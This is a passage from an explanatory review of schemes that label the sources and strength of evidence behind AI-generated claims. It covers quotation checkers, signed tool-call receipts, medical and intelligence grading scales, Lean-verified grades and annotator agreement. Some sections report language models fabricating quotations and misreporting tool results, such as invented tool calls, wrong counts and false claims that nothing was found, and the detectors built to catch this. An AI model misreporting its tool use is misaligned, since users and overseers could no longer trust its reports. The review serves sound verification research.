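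In INDRA, a program that contains no language model, rather than Claude, compares every quotation with the text of the documents before the user sees the answer, and removes any that it can't find. Akselrad and Proctor tested the system against Claude Sonnet 5 without these safeguards, using the same documents for both. None of INDRA's 3,643 quotations was fabricated, while Sonnet 5 produced a few that were in none of the documents. Sonnet 5 also credited real quotations to the wrong document 5.1% of the time with a light load of documents and 9.2% with a heavy one, compared with 0.5% and 0.6% for INDRA.

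The zero is partly a result of the design, since a filter that deletes unmatched quotations should leave none behind. It is still valuable to historians, who can't use invented quotations. These figures cover only quotations, though. Akselrad and Proctor list benchmarks for fabrication and misattribution, for performance as the input grows, for the quotation checker and for resistance to hostile instructions hidden in documents, but none for whether INDRA tags sentences correctly.

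### Can text matching settle a paraphrase?

A quotation can be checked by searching the source document for its words. INDRA's program does this with four levels of approximate matching, because software that turns scanned pages into text often misreads old documents.

Paraphrases are harder to check because shared wording doesn't reliably indicate shared meaning. Suppose the trial report states that "blood pressure fell by 9 mmHg on the drug and by 2 mmHg on placebo". A model might write that "volunteers given the dummy pill saw a drop of two points", which is a fair paraphrase of the second half but shares hardly any words with it. Another model might write that "blood pressure fell by 2 mmHg on the drug and by 9 mmHg on placebo". Every word of this is in the report, but it reverses the result. A strict matching program would wrongly reject the first sentence, and a loose one would wrongly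 accept the second.

Programs can compare passages by estimating numerically how similar their meanings are, but this doesn't work very well either. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) tried it as a baseline for catching false statements about the results of software tools. It caught 52% of the errors and raised false alarms on 18% of the error-free responses. Basu reports that it often flagged correct paraphrases.

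Checking a paraphrase therefore takes the same judgement as a support verdict. A person or a model can make that judgement, but a matching program can't, except perhaps for simple details such as names and dates. Akselrad and Proctor write that the program tags any claim "not verifiably present" in the documents, and that the domain knowledge tag therefore does not depend on the model's own report. This is hard to accept as it stands, because their article describes a matching method only for quotations. Either the program rejects many faithful paraphrases or something else decides which ones to accept.

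Even a perfect match wouldn't show how the model arrived at a claim. If the trial report did explain that the drug widens small arteries, a model could have taken claim (c) from the report, or written it from parametric knowledge and added the citation afterwards, and the sentence would look the same. Akselrad and Proctor are experimenting with models whose parameters are publicly available, which they hope will make these cases easier to tell apart. Most readers can do without this information, because they mainly need to know where to check the claim, and they could check it in the report either way. It is safer to read most source labels as showing where the evidence is than as showing how the model wrote the sentence.

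### Receipts for tool calls

Many models now work as agents that act through software tools such as an email search or a web browser. An agent's claims often depend on tool results that the user usually can't see. If an agent reports three emails from Alice, it may have miscounted or never searched. Basu's system, NabaOS, checks such claims against a log of the tool calls.

Its six categories come from Indian epistemology, mainly the Nyāya school, which has debated the valid sources of knowledge for nearly two thousand years. Basu describes his use of them as an engineering adaptation, not an interpretation of the philosophy. The examples in the table are based on his, except for the comparison example, which is invented.

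| Category | Example | How NabaOS checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tool output (*pratyakṣa*) | Alice sent you 3 emails | compares the number and other facts with the log |
| Inference (*anumāna*) | Alice seems worried about the deadline | confirms that the emails behind the inference exist |
| Comparison (*upamāna*) | This bill is much like last month's | no procedure given |
| External source (*śabda*) | Rates will rise, according to Reuters | confirms that the agent fetched a Reuters page |
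| Absence (*abhāva*) | No emails matched your search | confirms that the tool returned nothing |
| Ungrounded | any claim without tool evidence | flags it as impossible to verify |

When the model calls a tool, a separate program runs it and adds a receipt to the log. The receipt lists an identification number, the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts, such as who sent each email. It also includes digital fingerprints of the tool's input and output. The program signs the receipt with a secret key. The model is never given the key, so it can't forge a receipt for a search that didn't happen.

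The signature is a code that the program calculates from the key and some of the receipt's contents. Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate it. But in the format he gives, the signature covers only the identification number, the tool's name, the two fingerprints and the time. It omits the number of results and the key facts, which NabaOS compares with the model's claims. Someone able to edit the stored receipts could therefore change those fields without invalidating the signature, though comparing the receipt with the original output would expose the change. The omission probably matters little in practice, since the model can't access the stored receipts, but it would be easy to fix.

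The model receives the tool's output and the receipt numbers. After its answer, it must list each factual claim with a category and the number of the receipt that supports it. Basu found that Claude did this about 92% of the time, GPT-4 88% and open-weight models 85%. NabaOS treats an answer without the list as entirely ungrounded. This is cautious, but it can put an accurate report of a tool's output in the same category as a guess.

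NabaOS can detect a wrong count, a reference to a nonexistent receipt or a false report that a search found nothing, whether or not the model has labelled its claims. Mislabelled inferences are harder to detect. If the model labels the inference "Alice is worried" as direct tool output, NabaOS has to use rules of thumb to compare the sentence with the facts on the receipt, and Basu acknowledges that this is less reliable. If a model labelled everything as direct output, many of its inferences could go undetected.

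The checks also test less than the category names suggest. For an inference, NabaOS confirms that the premises exist but doesn't check whether the conclusion follows from them. For an external source, it confirms that the agent opened the page, but the page could still contradict the claim. An empty search result may only mean that someone misspelled Alice's name. Basu acknowledges the first limit, saying that NabaOS doesn't judge an agent's reasoning.

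### How often NabaOS catches errors

Basu tested NabaOS on a benchmark of 1,800 artificial scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Each contained a user's request, simulated tool results and a response. He planted errors in 1,200 of the responses and left 600 correct. Three annotators labelled the claims, and their agreement was high (average pairwise kappa 0.87), perhaps because the scenarios are tidier than real conversations.

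| Planted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| False report that nothing was found | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference stated as fact | 82.3% |
| Source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but these figures don't support it. The benchmark has 200 errors of each type, so the overall rate should be the simple average of the six, which is about 87%. His results by language do average about 91%, and each language also has the same number of errors, so the two sets of results can't both be right. He also describes the detection of invented tool calls as deterministic. A lookup should always catch a receipt that doesn't exist, and he doesn't explain why 5.8% of these errors got through.

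Even at 87%, NabaOS's detection rate would be well above that of the best alternative Basu tried, which detected 68% of the errors. NabaOS also raised false alarms on only 4% of the correct responses and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. But the paper is a preprint by a single author, who designed both the system and the test, and the planted errors are of the kinds that receipts are meant to catch. Basu notes that real errors may be subtler. For example, a model might describe an email in a slightly misleading way without changing any fact on the receipt.

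NabaOS turns its checks into five trust levels for the user. Basu compared them with the correct answers in the benchmark:

| Trust level | Claims that were correct |
|---|---|
| Fully verified | 98.7% |
| Mostly verified | 94.2% |
| Partial | 82.5% |
| Unreliable | 23.4% |
| Ungrounded | 71.2% |

Most of the ungrounded claims were correct, while most of the unreliable ones were wrong, which is another reason not to count a missing source as an error. The 71.2% figure is hard to interpret, though, because Basu describes it as the accuracy of the model's parametric knowledge but also says that ungrounded claims are opinions with no correct answer. All five percentages also depend on how many errors he planted, so a "fully verified" claim in ordinary use may not have a 98.7% chance of being correct.

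### The trial summary under the three designs

The next table applies each design's definitions to the four claims in the trial summary. The NabaOS entries are for a case where an agent fetched the trial report with a tool and the receipt lists the enrolment and the two changes in blood pressure. All the entries come from reading the definitions, not from running the systems.

| Claim | *TROVE* | INDRA | NabaOS |
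|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 240 patients enrolled | quotation | no tag, direct evidence | direct tool output |
| (b) 7 mmHg more than placebo | inference | interpretation | inference |
| (c) widens small arteries | no source sentence, so no label | domain knowledge | ungrounded |
| (d) no strokes | no source sentence, so no label | domain knowledge | ungrounded, or absence |

All three designs separate (a) from (b). The label on (b) indicates that the reader should redo the subtraction, which is necessary because the NabaOS check wouldn't. It would confirm only that the receipt contains the figures 9 and 2, so a wrong answer such as "8 mmHg" would also pass. Basu proposes rerunning calculations only for agents whose tool calls NabaOS can't log.

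None of the designs reliably separates (c) from (d). INDRA's "domain knowledge" tag suits the textbook fact in (c), but it makes the guess in (d) sound better informed than it is, because the model can't have learned from its training what happened to patients in a trial it had never read about. INDRA also requires the model to report when the documents contain no evidence for a claim. If the model followed that rule here, the summary would state that the report does not mention strokes, which is true and more useful than the guess.

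NabaOS could make a worse mistake with (d). Suppose the agent searches the report for the word "stroke" and finds nothing. The model then writes that no patient had a stroke and labels this as a claim of absence. The invented claim would pass, because the check for absence only tests whether the tool returned an empty result. But the empty result only shows that the word is not in the report. A scheme could avoid the mistake by using separate labels for "the search found nothing" and "it didn't happen".

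The label "inference" on (b) is also less informative than it looks, because it covers both the subtraction, which anyone can check in seconds, and the causal claim in "lowered", which is much harder to check.

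## How do schemes grade the strength of the evidence?

A strength grade can distinguish the subtraction in claim (b) from the causal claim. Doctors, intelligence analysts and climate scientists had such scales long before language models existed. The scales grade different things, so words such as "high" and "likely" don't mean the same thing on every scale.

### GRADE in medicine

Many medical guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. The rating reflects how sure reviewers are that the true effect of a treatment is close to the estimate. Reviewers rate all the studies of one outcome together, so the evidence for the same drug can be high for its effect on blood pressure and very low for its effect on strokes.

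Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers only record what happened to people who did or didn't take it, usually starts at low. Reviewers then move the grade down, by one level or sometimes two, for any of five problems:

- risk of bias, such as many patients dropping out
- inconsistency, when studies find different effects for no clear reason
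- indirectness, when the patients, treatment or outcome differ from those in the question
- imprecision, when there are too few patients to pin the effect down
- publication bias, when studies with disappointing results have probably gone unpublished

They can also move a grade up, mostly for observational studies without those problems. One reason is a large effect, such as a doubling or halving of the risk. Another is that higher doses have bigger effects. The third is that any remaining bias would probably have made the effect look smaller than it is.

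Suppose the trial in the report did assign patients at random. Under GRADE, the evidence for claim (b) would start at high and might drop to moderate, because a trial of 240 patients leaves a wide margin of error. As evidence on whether the drug prevents strokes, the same trial would drop at least one more level for indirectness, because it measured blood pressure. GRADE doesn't apply to claim (a), because the number of patients who enrolled isn't a treatment effect.

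### The Admiralty Code

The Admiralty Code comes from British naval intelligence, and NATO countries still use versions of it. An analyst gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | completely reliable | 1 | confirmed by other sources |
| B | usually reliable | 2 | probably true |
| C | fairly reliable | 3 | possibly true |
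| D | not usually reliable | 4 | doubtful |
| E | unreliable | 5 | improbable |
| F | reliability cannot be judged | 6 | truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on the source's record, and the number depends on how well the information fits what the analyst already knows. Analysts grade the two separately because a source's record doesn't settle whether a particular report is true. A report graded E1, for example, comes from an unreliable source but has been confirmed by other sources.

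F and 6 mean that the source or claim can't be judged, so they don't belong at the bottom of their scales. A new source gets an F because nobody knows its record, which may turn out to be excellent. A program that used the numbers as a score from 1 to 6 would rank a claim that can't be judged below an improbable one.

The source labels in the previous section could not reliably separate claims (c) and (d), but the two get different codes here. Both get an F because they come from the model with no identifiable source. A pharmacology textbook could confirm that the drug widens small arteries, which would make (c) an F1. There is no evidence about whether any patient had a stroke, so (d) is an F6.

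### Likelihood and confidence in US intelligence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, separates how likely an event is from how much confidence the analyst has in the basis for that judgement. For likelihood, analysts have to use one of two sets of words, each tied to the same seven ranges:

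| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic. It is separate from likelihood, and either can be high when the other is not. For example, a person who has tested a coin thousands of times can have high confidence that heads has a roughly even chance, while someone who has heard a single rumour about a coup might call it likely, but with low confidence.

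ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst therefore can't write "We have high confidence that the attack is unlikely" and has to use two sentences instead. The National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, reports that senior readers had found such combinations confusing and that repeated revisions of the guidance never defined the confidence levels clearly. ODNI's directive mentions "high confidence" as an example but doesn't define it, and assigns numbers only to the seven likelihood terms.

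The same directive requires analysts to distinguish three kinds of statement. Underlying information is what the sources report. Assumptions are suppositions that frame or support an argument. Judgements are conclusions drawn from the information, the analysis and the assumptions. In claim (b), the falls of 9 and 2 mmHg are information, and the conclusion that the drug caused the difference is a judgement. That judgement depends on the assumption that the two groups of patients were otherwise alike. When an argument depends on an assumption like this, analysts must state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. A reader of the trial summary would learn more from that explanation than from the label "inference".

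### Evidence and agreement in climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also uses two measures. Its *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (2017), which came out of a meeting in 2010, has authors express confidence in words and probability in numbers. Confidence depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far it agrees. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), the previous guidance had supplied terms for the amount of evidence. The longer list of criteria makes it harder to treat a large number of poor studies as strong evidence.

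Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. A single good study that nobody disputes might count as limited evidence with high agreement. Authors then choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. No formula converts the two ratings into a confidence level, but confidence should rise as either rating does.

The IPCC's probability scale differs from ODNI's. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. On ODNI's, "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Language models are trained on a great deal of both kinds of writing, and on a vast amount of text in which "likely" has no fixed meaning. A label that uses the word therefore needs to include the name of the scale.

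### Grades that can only fall

In all four human systems, people weigh the evidence case by case, and they can weigh it differently. In *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, Ren (2026) instead builds grades into Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step. Ren's system, EG-VAR, answers questions about tables of data.

A language model first asks for a tool to look up, count or add values in the table. A separate program runs the tool and records the result in a form that the model can't write itself. The system then applies rules that Ren calls lifts, prepared in advance for each table, to turn facts about cells into claims about the world. One lift, for a table of craters, specifies that the "name" column identifies the crater in each row, so the row with the largest diameter describes the largest crater. The model then proposes a proof of its answer, and Lean checks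 it. If the proof passes, the system labels the answer "verified". If the model runs out of attempts, the system abstains.

The four grades are verified, supported, plausible and speculative. Only a tool result can create verified evidence. The model's rules of thumb can enter a proof only as plausible or speculative. Evidence can fall to a lower grade, for example when the data go out of date or sources conflict, but no rule moves it to a higher one.

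A conclusion therefore can't be graded higher than its weakest premise. Suppose a tool reads both blood-pressure figures from the trial report, but a trial registry gives a different figure for the placebo group. Suppose also that the model only assumes the two groups were alike at the start.

| Step | Statement | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blood pressure fell by 9 mmHg on the drug | verified: tool result |
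| 2 | It fell by 2 mmHg on placebo | supported: sources conflict |
| 3 | The difference was 7 mmHg | supported: follows from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | The two groups were otherwise alike | plausible: the model's assumption |
| 5 | The drug caused the difference | plausible: follows from 3 and 4 |

Step 3 can be graded no higher than supported. A verified conclusion would need two verified premises, and nothing can raise step 2's grade. Step 1 can be lowered to supported, which gives both premises the same grade. The same reasoning limits step 5 to plausible. In a longer derivation, no step can have a higher grade than its lowest-graded premise. The grades also rank the subtraction above the causal claim, which the label "inference" could not do.

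This argument assumes that no inference rule returns a higher grade than it receives. The lifts that Ren prints meet this condition, but they accept only verified evidence and return only verified conclusions. Steps 3 and 5 would need additional rules for the lower grades.

### What "verified" guarantees

In EG-VAR, "verified" means that the answer follows from the table, which may itself be wrong. To test this, Ren changed Egypt's population in one table to 12. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working with tools but without proofs, looked up 12 for Egypt and about 25 million for Yemen, but still answered in all three attempts that Egypt had more people. EG-VAR answered Yemen every time, which followed from the altered table, although Egypt actually has more people.

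On 120 questions about unaltered tables, EG-VAR got every answer right, compared with 114 for the same model with the same tools. But it had received a ready-made formal version of each question. When Sonnet had to write the formal version too, about 84% of the outcomes were correct. In four cases the model produced a valid proof of the wrong thing. In one, asked for the average market value of the top five oil and gas companies, Sonnet left out "top five" and averaged all the oil and gas companies in the table. The result still counted as verified.

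Mistaken lifts could cause the same kind of error, as Ren acknowledges. For the tests, Claude Sonnet drafted the lifts, GPT-5.4 reviewed them and Lean checked their form. Ren looked for patterns of failure but did not correct individual entries, so the human check was fairly light. The tests scored only verified answers and abstentions, so nobody has yet tried the three lower grades in practice.

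### Two hard cases for the weakest-premise rule

The rule is too strict when independent sources corroborate each other. Suppose three people involved in the drug trial separately report that no patient had a stroke. Each is four times as likely to report this if it is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, one report makes the odds 4 to 1, or 80%. Three independent reports make them 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98%. If each report is only plausible, Ren's rules leave the claim at plausible no matter how many reports there are.

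A conclusion that needs all its premises should be graded no higher than the lowest-graded one, because it fails if any of them does. This limit doesn't apply to corroborating reports, because the claim can still be supported if one of them is wrong. The Admiralty Code accounts for corroboration in its top rating for information, "confirmed by other sources". GRADE accounts for it in part. Pooling several small trials can remove the imprecision that lowered each trial's grade, but adding more studies with the same bias doesn't cancel that bias.

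Ren proposes lowering a claim from verified to supported when sources disagree, but does not propose raising a claim's grade when they agree. This caution has some merit. If all three reports repeat one press release, the odds are still only 4 to 1. A program that raised grades for agreement would have to identify which sources were independent, which is often hard to do for web pages.

The rule gives too high a grade to a conclusion that depends on a long chain of likely steps. Suppose an argument has ten independent premises, each graded "supported" and each with a 90% chance of being true. The conclusion is also graded "supported", but the chance that all ten premises are true is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Even with seven premises, the chance is below half. The conclusion might still be true for some other reason, but the argument supports it much less than the grade implies.

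Taking the lowest grade still gives a valid upper limit here, because the chance that all the premises hold can't be higher than the chance that the least likely one does. The argument reaches that limit only if the other premises all hold whenever the least likely one does. But a reader will take the grade as an estimate. Showing the number of uncertain premises beside the grade would help, since "supported, ten uncertain premises" is a much better warning than "supported". We can learn little about this problem from Ren's test questions, because most needed one tool result and none needed more than four.

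### Labels computed from scores

*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) grades the strength of evidence numerically. KLM specifies a record that accompanies a model's answer and links the answer's claims to evidence. Ozturk founded Nage AI, which maintains KLM and builds a system based on it, and Aydiner advises the company. They disclose these ties and report their failures in unusual detail.

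The record includes scores for evidence, coherence and freshness. It also has two confidence figures. Declared confidence is the figure the system reports, and grounded confidence comes from recorded components. "Attributed mass" is apparently the share of the answer that can be traced to something through the record. A program checks the following rules in order and stops at the first that fits.

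| Order | Label | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | speculative | evidence below 0.05 |
| 2 | contested | coherence below 0.40 and evidence at least 0.20 |
| 3 | outdated | freshness below 0.30 |
| 4 | stable | grounded confidence at least 0.65, evidence at least 0.60, coherence at least 0.72 and attributed mass at least 0.65 |
| 5 | probable | evidence at least 0.35 and declared confidence at least 0.45, or grounded confidence at least 0.55 |
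| 6 | uncertain | anything else |

An answer that scores 0.70 for evidence, 0.35 for coherence and 0.20 for freshness meets the rules for both "contested" and "outdated". It gets "contested", so the reader doesn't learn that the evidence is old. The labels mix different kinds of problem, and only some labels form a scale of strength. Anyone with the scores can use the thresholds to recompute the label. But Ozturk and Aydiner present the thresholds as one option in the specification, not as the formula their live system uses, and report no test of whether "stable" answers are right more often than "probable" ones.

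### Missing measurements

KLM requires the record to mark an unavailable score as missing and give a reason, instead of entering zero. The program then skips any condition that needs that score. For example, if nobody could establish the age of the evidence, a freshness score of zero would make the answer "outdated", whereas a missing score lets the program move on to the next rule. The Admiralty Code likewise uses F and 6 to distinguish a missing assessment from a low one.

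The program skips the evidence rule when the evidence score is missing, so an answer with no score can get a better label than one with a low score. An answer with a measured evidence score of 0.04 is "speculative", but if that score is missing, the answer can still become "probable" on a grounded confidence of 0.55. Readers therefore need to see the list of missing scores as well as the label. The wording is also unclear about whether a missing coherence score rules out "stable" or only removes one of its four conditions.

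Nage AI's own system did not always follow the requirement. Ozturk and Aydiner describe one record from live use that failed a check because four missing values had no reason attached. The missing values were details of internal policies, not evidence scores.

### A support score that ranked contradictions first

Ozturk and Aydiner also tested a score that estimates support from the words a claim shares with its evidence. They used 105 constructed claims, of which the evidence supported 29, contradicted 64 and did not address 12. One test paired each unaddressed claim with each contradicted claim and measured the share of pairs in which the unaddressed claim scored higher, counting ties as half. This share is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). They had registered a minimum AUC of 0.65, but both versions of the score they tested got 0.008.

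The silent claim came out ahead in only about six of the 12 × 64 = 768 pairs, whereas random guessing would put it ahead in about half. The score separated the two groups almost perfectly, but in the opposite direction from the one the test required.

The cause is the same weakness that makes text matching unreliable for paraphrases. "The trial enrolled 420 patients" contradicts the trial report but shares nearly all its words with the true statement, while "No patient had a stroke" shares very few words with anything in the report.

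Reversing the score would raise the AUC to 0.992, but the score would still not measure support. Contradicted claims averaged 0.890 and supported claims 0.780, so a high score mainly shows that the claim and the evidence are about the same thing. If a system used this score as the evidence score in the table of rules, the average contradicted claim would easily pass the 0.60 threshold for "stable". Ozturk and Aydiner report that their live system records the word-overlap score but does not use it to set the label or the grounded confidence.

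The test claims were deliberately difficult and only 12 were silent, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary text. Still, the result is a good reason to measure support and contradiction separately, as KLM requires.

Ozturk and Aydiner then tested a separate program that looks for conflicting numbers, dates, names and negations. On 95 other constructed claims, it caught 52 of 59 contradictions and wrongly flagged 3 of 26 supported claims and none of the 10 claims that the evidence did not address. It did much worse on 236 answers that a live system had generated. The version that looked only for contradictions caught 19 of the 59 answers with invented content and flagged 34 of the 137 clean ones. A version that also flagged claims the evidence did not address caught 33 but flagged 46 clean answers. Neither version met the criteria set in advance, and Ozturk and Aydiner report that the program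 is not connected to the live scores.

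## How well do human annotators agree on the labels?

People who label the same claims against the same evidence usually agree well beyond chance but still disagree on a sizeable minority of claims. When they judge whether the evidence supports a claim, kappa or alpha is mostly between 0.4 and 0.8.

### Labels on model-written text

In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) tested labels on claims much like those in the trial summary. They used GraphRAG, a system that answers questions about large collections of documents with a language model, to answer 20 questions from 1,479 news articles. Claimify then extracted 560 claims from the answers. Four annotators, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, checked each claim against nine or ten articles. One of the two researchers also labelled every claim, with access to all the articles. The labels were "all parts are supported", "at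 least one part is refuted", "conflicting evidence with no clear resolution", "insufficient evidence" and "I don't understand the claim".

Overall agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.49. Annotators could also mark any label as uncertain. Alpha was 0.68 for the 56% of claims where nobody did so and 0.38 for the rest, so one annotator's uncertainty was a fairly good sign that others would disagree about the label.

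Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed the disagreements and attributed some to mistakes and others to reasonable differences in how people read the claim or the evidence. They give no counts or examples of either, so it is unclear how much alpha could have risen with better training. For 19% of the claims, the final label was the researcher's own, because the claim needed other articles, there was no majority label, or the two researchers thought the annotators had made a mistake.

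Rashkin and colleagues found higher agreement among annotators applying their "attributable to identified sources" standard. Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad trained for the task, and five of them judged each output. Their alpha on whether the source supported everything in the output was 0.69 for news summaries, 0.74 for captions describing tables, and 0.76 and 0.79 for two sets of conversational answers. The task was simpler than Metropolitansky and Larson's, because each output had one source and the annotators chose between only two labels.

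Two of the researchers also labelled 50 summaries and 50 answers, and discussed them until they agreed. The annotators agreed less with these expert labels (alpha 0.61 for summaries and 0.54 for answers) than with each other. The experts were usually stricter. On whether a summary was understandable without its source, alpha between annotators and experts was −0.04, slightly worse than chance.

Agreement can be higher still when the evidence is a single quotation. For *Verifiable by Construction*, two annotators labelled 70 pairs of clinical claims and quotations as fully supported, partially supported or neither. They agreed on 64 pairs, and kappa was 0.85.

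Model-written text isn't necessarily harder to label than human text. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) made a rare direct comparison, using 90 sentences in which scientists cite other work. Three annotators labelled each citation as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or just mentioning it. They agreed about as well on versions written by GPT-5.1. These labels describe the writer's attitude to the cited work, though, so the result may not carry over to support verdicts.

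### Labels on human-written text

*FEVER*'s annotators had to find the evidence as well as judge it. Five annotators labelled each of 7,506 randomly chosen claims, and kappa was 0.68. The claims were short and each contained one fact. Thorne and colleagues had also removed the 6.63% of the original claims that annotators flagged as too vague or ambiguous.

Agreement was lower on claims adapted from questions that people had typed into a search engine. For *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers reword yes-or-no questions of this kind as claims, such as "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild". Other workers compared the claims with sections of Wikipedia articles. Kappa was 0.36 overall and 0.52 for the introductions to articles. The 0.52 is fairer to compare with *FEVER*'s 0.68, because *FEVER* used only introductions.

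*CsFEVER and CTKFacts* (2022) applied *FEVER*'s three verdicts to Czech news. Alpha was 0.56 for the 1,776 claims that at least two annotators labelled.

Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Automated Factchecking*, worked with Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, to develop labels for recognising claims, the step before checking them. Eighty volunteers from the charity's newsletter sorted 6,304 sentences from the subtitles of political television programmes into seven categories: personal experience, quantity, correlation or causation, laws or rules, prediction, other type of claim, and not a claim. Agreement among the volunteers, measured by alpha, was 0.46.

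Konstantinovskiy and colleagues' annotators disagreed most often over "not a claim" versus "other type of claim". This pair accounts for 668 of 1,718 disagreements, or 39%, and the next largest pair accounts for 129. The paper reports that most of the disagreement was between these two labels, but 39% is less than half.

*Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.80 when three annotators decided which of 60 sentences from academic papers contained claims. Agreement was lower when annotators marked the parts of each claim, with an alpha of 0.64 for the subject, 0.65 for the object and 0.46 for the predicate, which links them. Annotators may therefore agree that a sentence makes a claim but differ on what the claim is.

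| Study | Text | Annotators per item | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitansky and Larson | answers about news | 4 or 5 | 5 | alpha 0.49 |
| Rashkin and colleagues | answers, summaries and captions | 5 | 2 | alpha 0.69–0.79 |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | clinical answers | 2 | 3 | kappa 0.85 |
| Thorne and colleagues (*FEVER*) | claims written for the dataset | 5 | 3 | kappa 0.68 |
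| Thorne, Glockner and colleagues | claims from search questions | 2 or 5 | 3 | kappa 0.36 |
| *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* | Czech news claims | 2 or more | 3 | alpha 0.56 |
| Konstantinovskiy and colleagues | television subtitles | up to 5 | 7 | alpha 0.46 |
| *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* | academic papers | 3 | 2 | alpha 0.80 |

### How skewed labels lower kappa

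Suppose two annotators label 100 claims, most of which have good support:

| | Second annotator: supported | Second annotator: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: supported | 85 | 5 |
| First annotator: unsupported | 5 | 5 |

The two annotators agree on 90 of the 100 claims, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each marks 90% of the claims as supported, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

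Now suppose the annotators both mark the same 45 claims as supported and the same 45 as unsupported, and again disagree on the other ten, with each marking five of them as supported. They still agree on 90 claims, but chance agreement is only 0.50, so kappa is 0.80.

Some researchers treat this sensitivity as a flaw and use other coefficients. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021), for example, reports Randolph's kappa, which assumes that someone guessing would choose every label equally often. Another alternative, Gwet's AC1, uses a lower figure for chance agreement when one label dominates. The first table gives three very different results:

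| Coefficient | Chance agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.18 | 0.88 |

The low kappa reflects disagreement about unsupported claims that the other two figures do not show. Each annotator marked ten claims as unsupported, but they agreed on only five, so when one calls a claim unsupported, the other agrees only half the time. If the labels are meant to find unsupported claims, the kappa of 0.44 is a better guide to their reliability than 0.88.

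A more extreme case comes from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), in which two annotators checked 400 test questions for ambiguity. They agreed on 393 (98.3%), with a kappa of 0.453 and an AC1 of 0.982. The paper attributes the low kappa to the imbalance between the labels and calls the agreement near-perfect. But the figures imply that both annotators called about three questions ambiguous and disagreed on seven more. Both annotators' labels show that ambiguous questions were rare, which was the main thing the paper needed to establish. The labels would be much less useful for deciding which questions to remove.

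Ratings that cluster closely together also lower alpha. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators scored models' outputs from 0 to 10. Their scores for the coherence of the models' justifications were within one point of each other 92% of the time, yet alpha was −0.043. They agreed on roughly how good the justifications were overall, but not on which were better.

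### Why the figures can't simply be ranked

A kappa of 0.7 in one study may not mean better labelling than 0.5 in another, because agreement scores also depend on the mix of labels, the choice of coefficient and the sample. For example, *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* reports an alpha of 0.56, and a kappa of 0.63 on a smaller sample of the same dataset.

Some researchers report only raw agreement. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators labelled 49 claims from AI search tools and agreed on 87.8%. Kappa would be about 0.76 if each had marked half the claims as supported, but about 0.32 if each had marked 90% as supported.

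The agreement figures are also uncertain because the samples were small. The alpha of 0.80 for finding claims in academic papers has a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.92, and the alpha of 0.46 for predicates has a 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.66.

Agreement also depends on how much the items vary. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) had crowd workers rate how truthful public statements were. Alpha was between −0.02 and 0.10 within each of the three categories that professional fact-checkers had assigned. Statements in the same category differ less in truthfulness, so the workers have less real variation to agree about.

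Metropolitansky and Larson compare their results with *AmbiFC*, a later version of the dataset built from search questions. Their alpha was 0.68 for claims without reported uncertainty and 0.38 for uncertain ones, while *AmbiFC* had 0.55 and 0.21. They find this encouraging because their annotators had much more to read. But they also chose their annotators with a screening test, and the two sets of claims probably differed in difficulty, so the comparison can't show which instructions were better.

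Strength grades are ordered, so a disagreement between adjacent grades is less serious than one between distant grades. Researchers often account for this with a weighted kappa, which can penalise each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades. On GRADE's four levels (high, moderate, low and very low), a disagreement between high and moderate would count as 1, and one between high and very low as 9. A weighted kappa doesn't suit the Admiralty Code without changes, because it would treat F ("cannot be judged") as the grade furthest from A.

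Two reviewers can also reach the same grade for different reasons. If one lowers the grade for claim (b) from high to moderate because many patients dropped out, and the other does so because the trial was small, this will count as perfect agreement when the coefficient is calculated.

### Why annotators disagree
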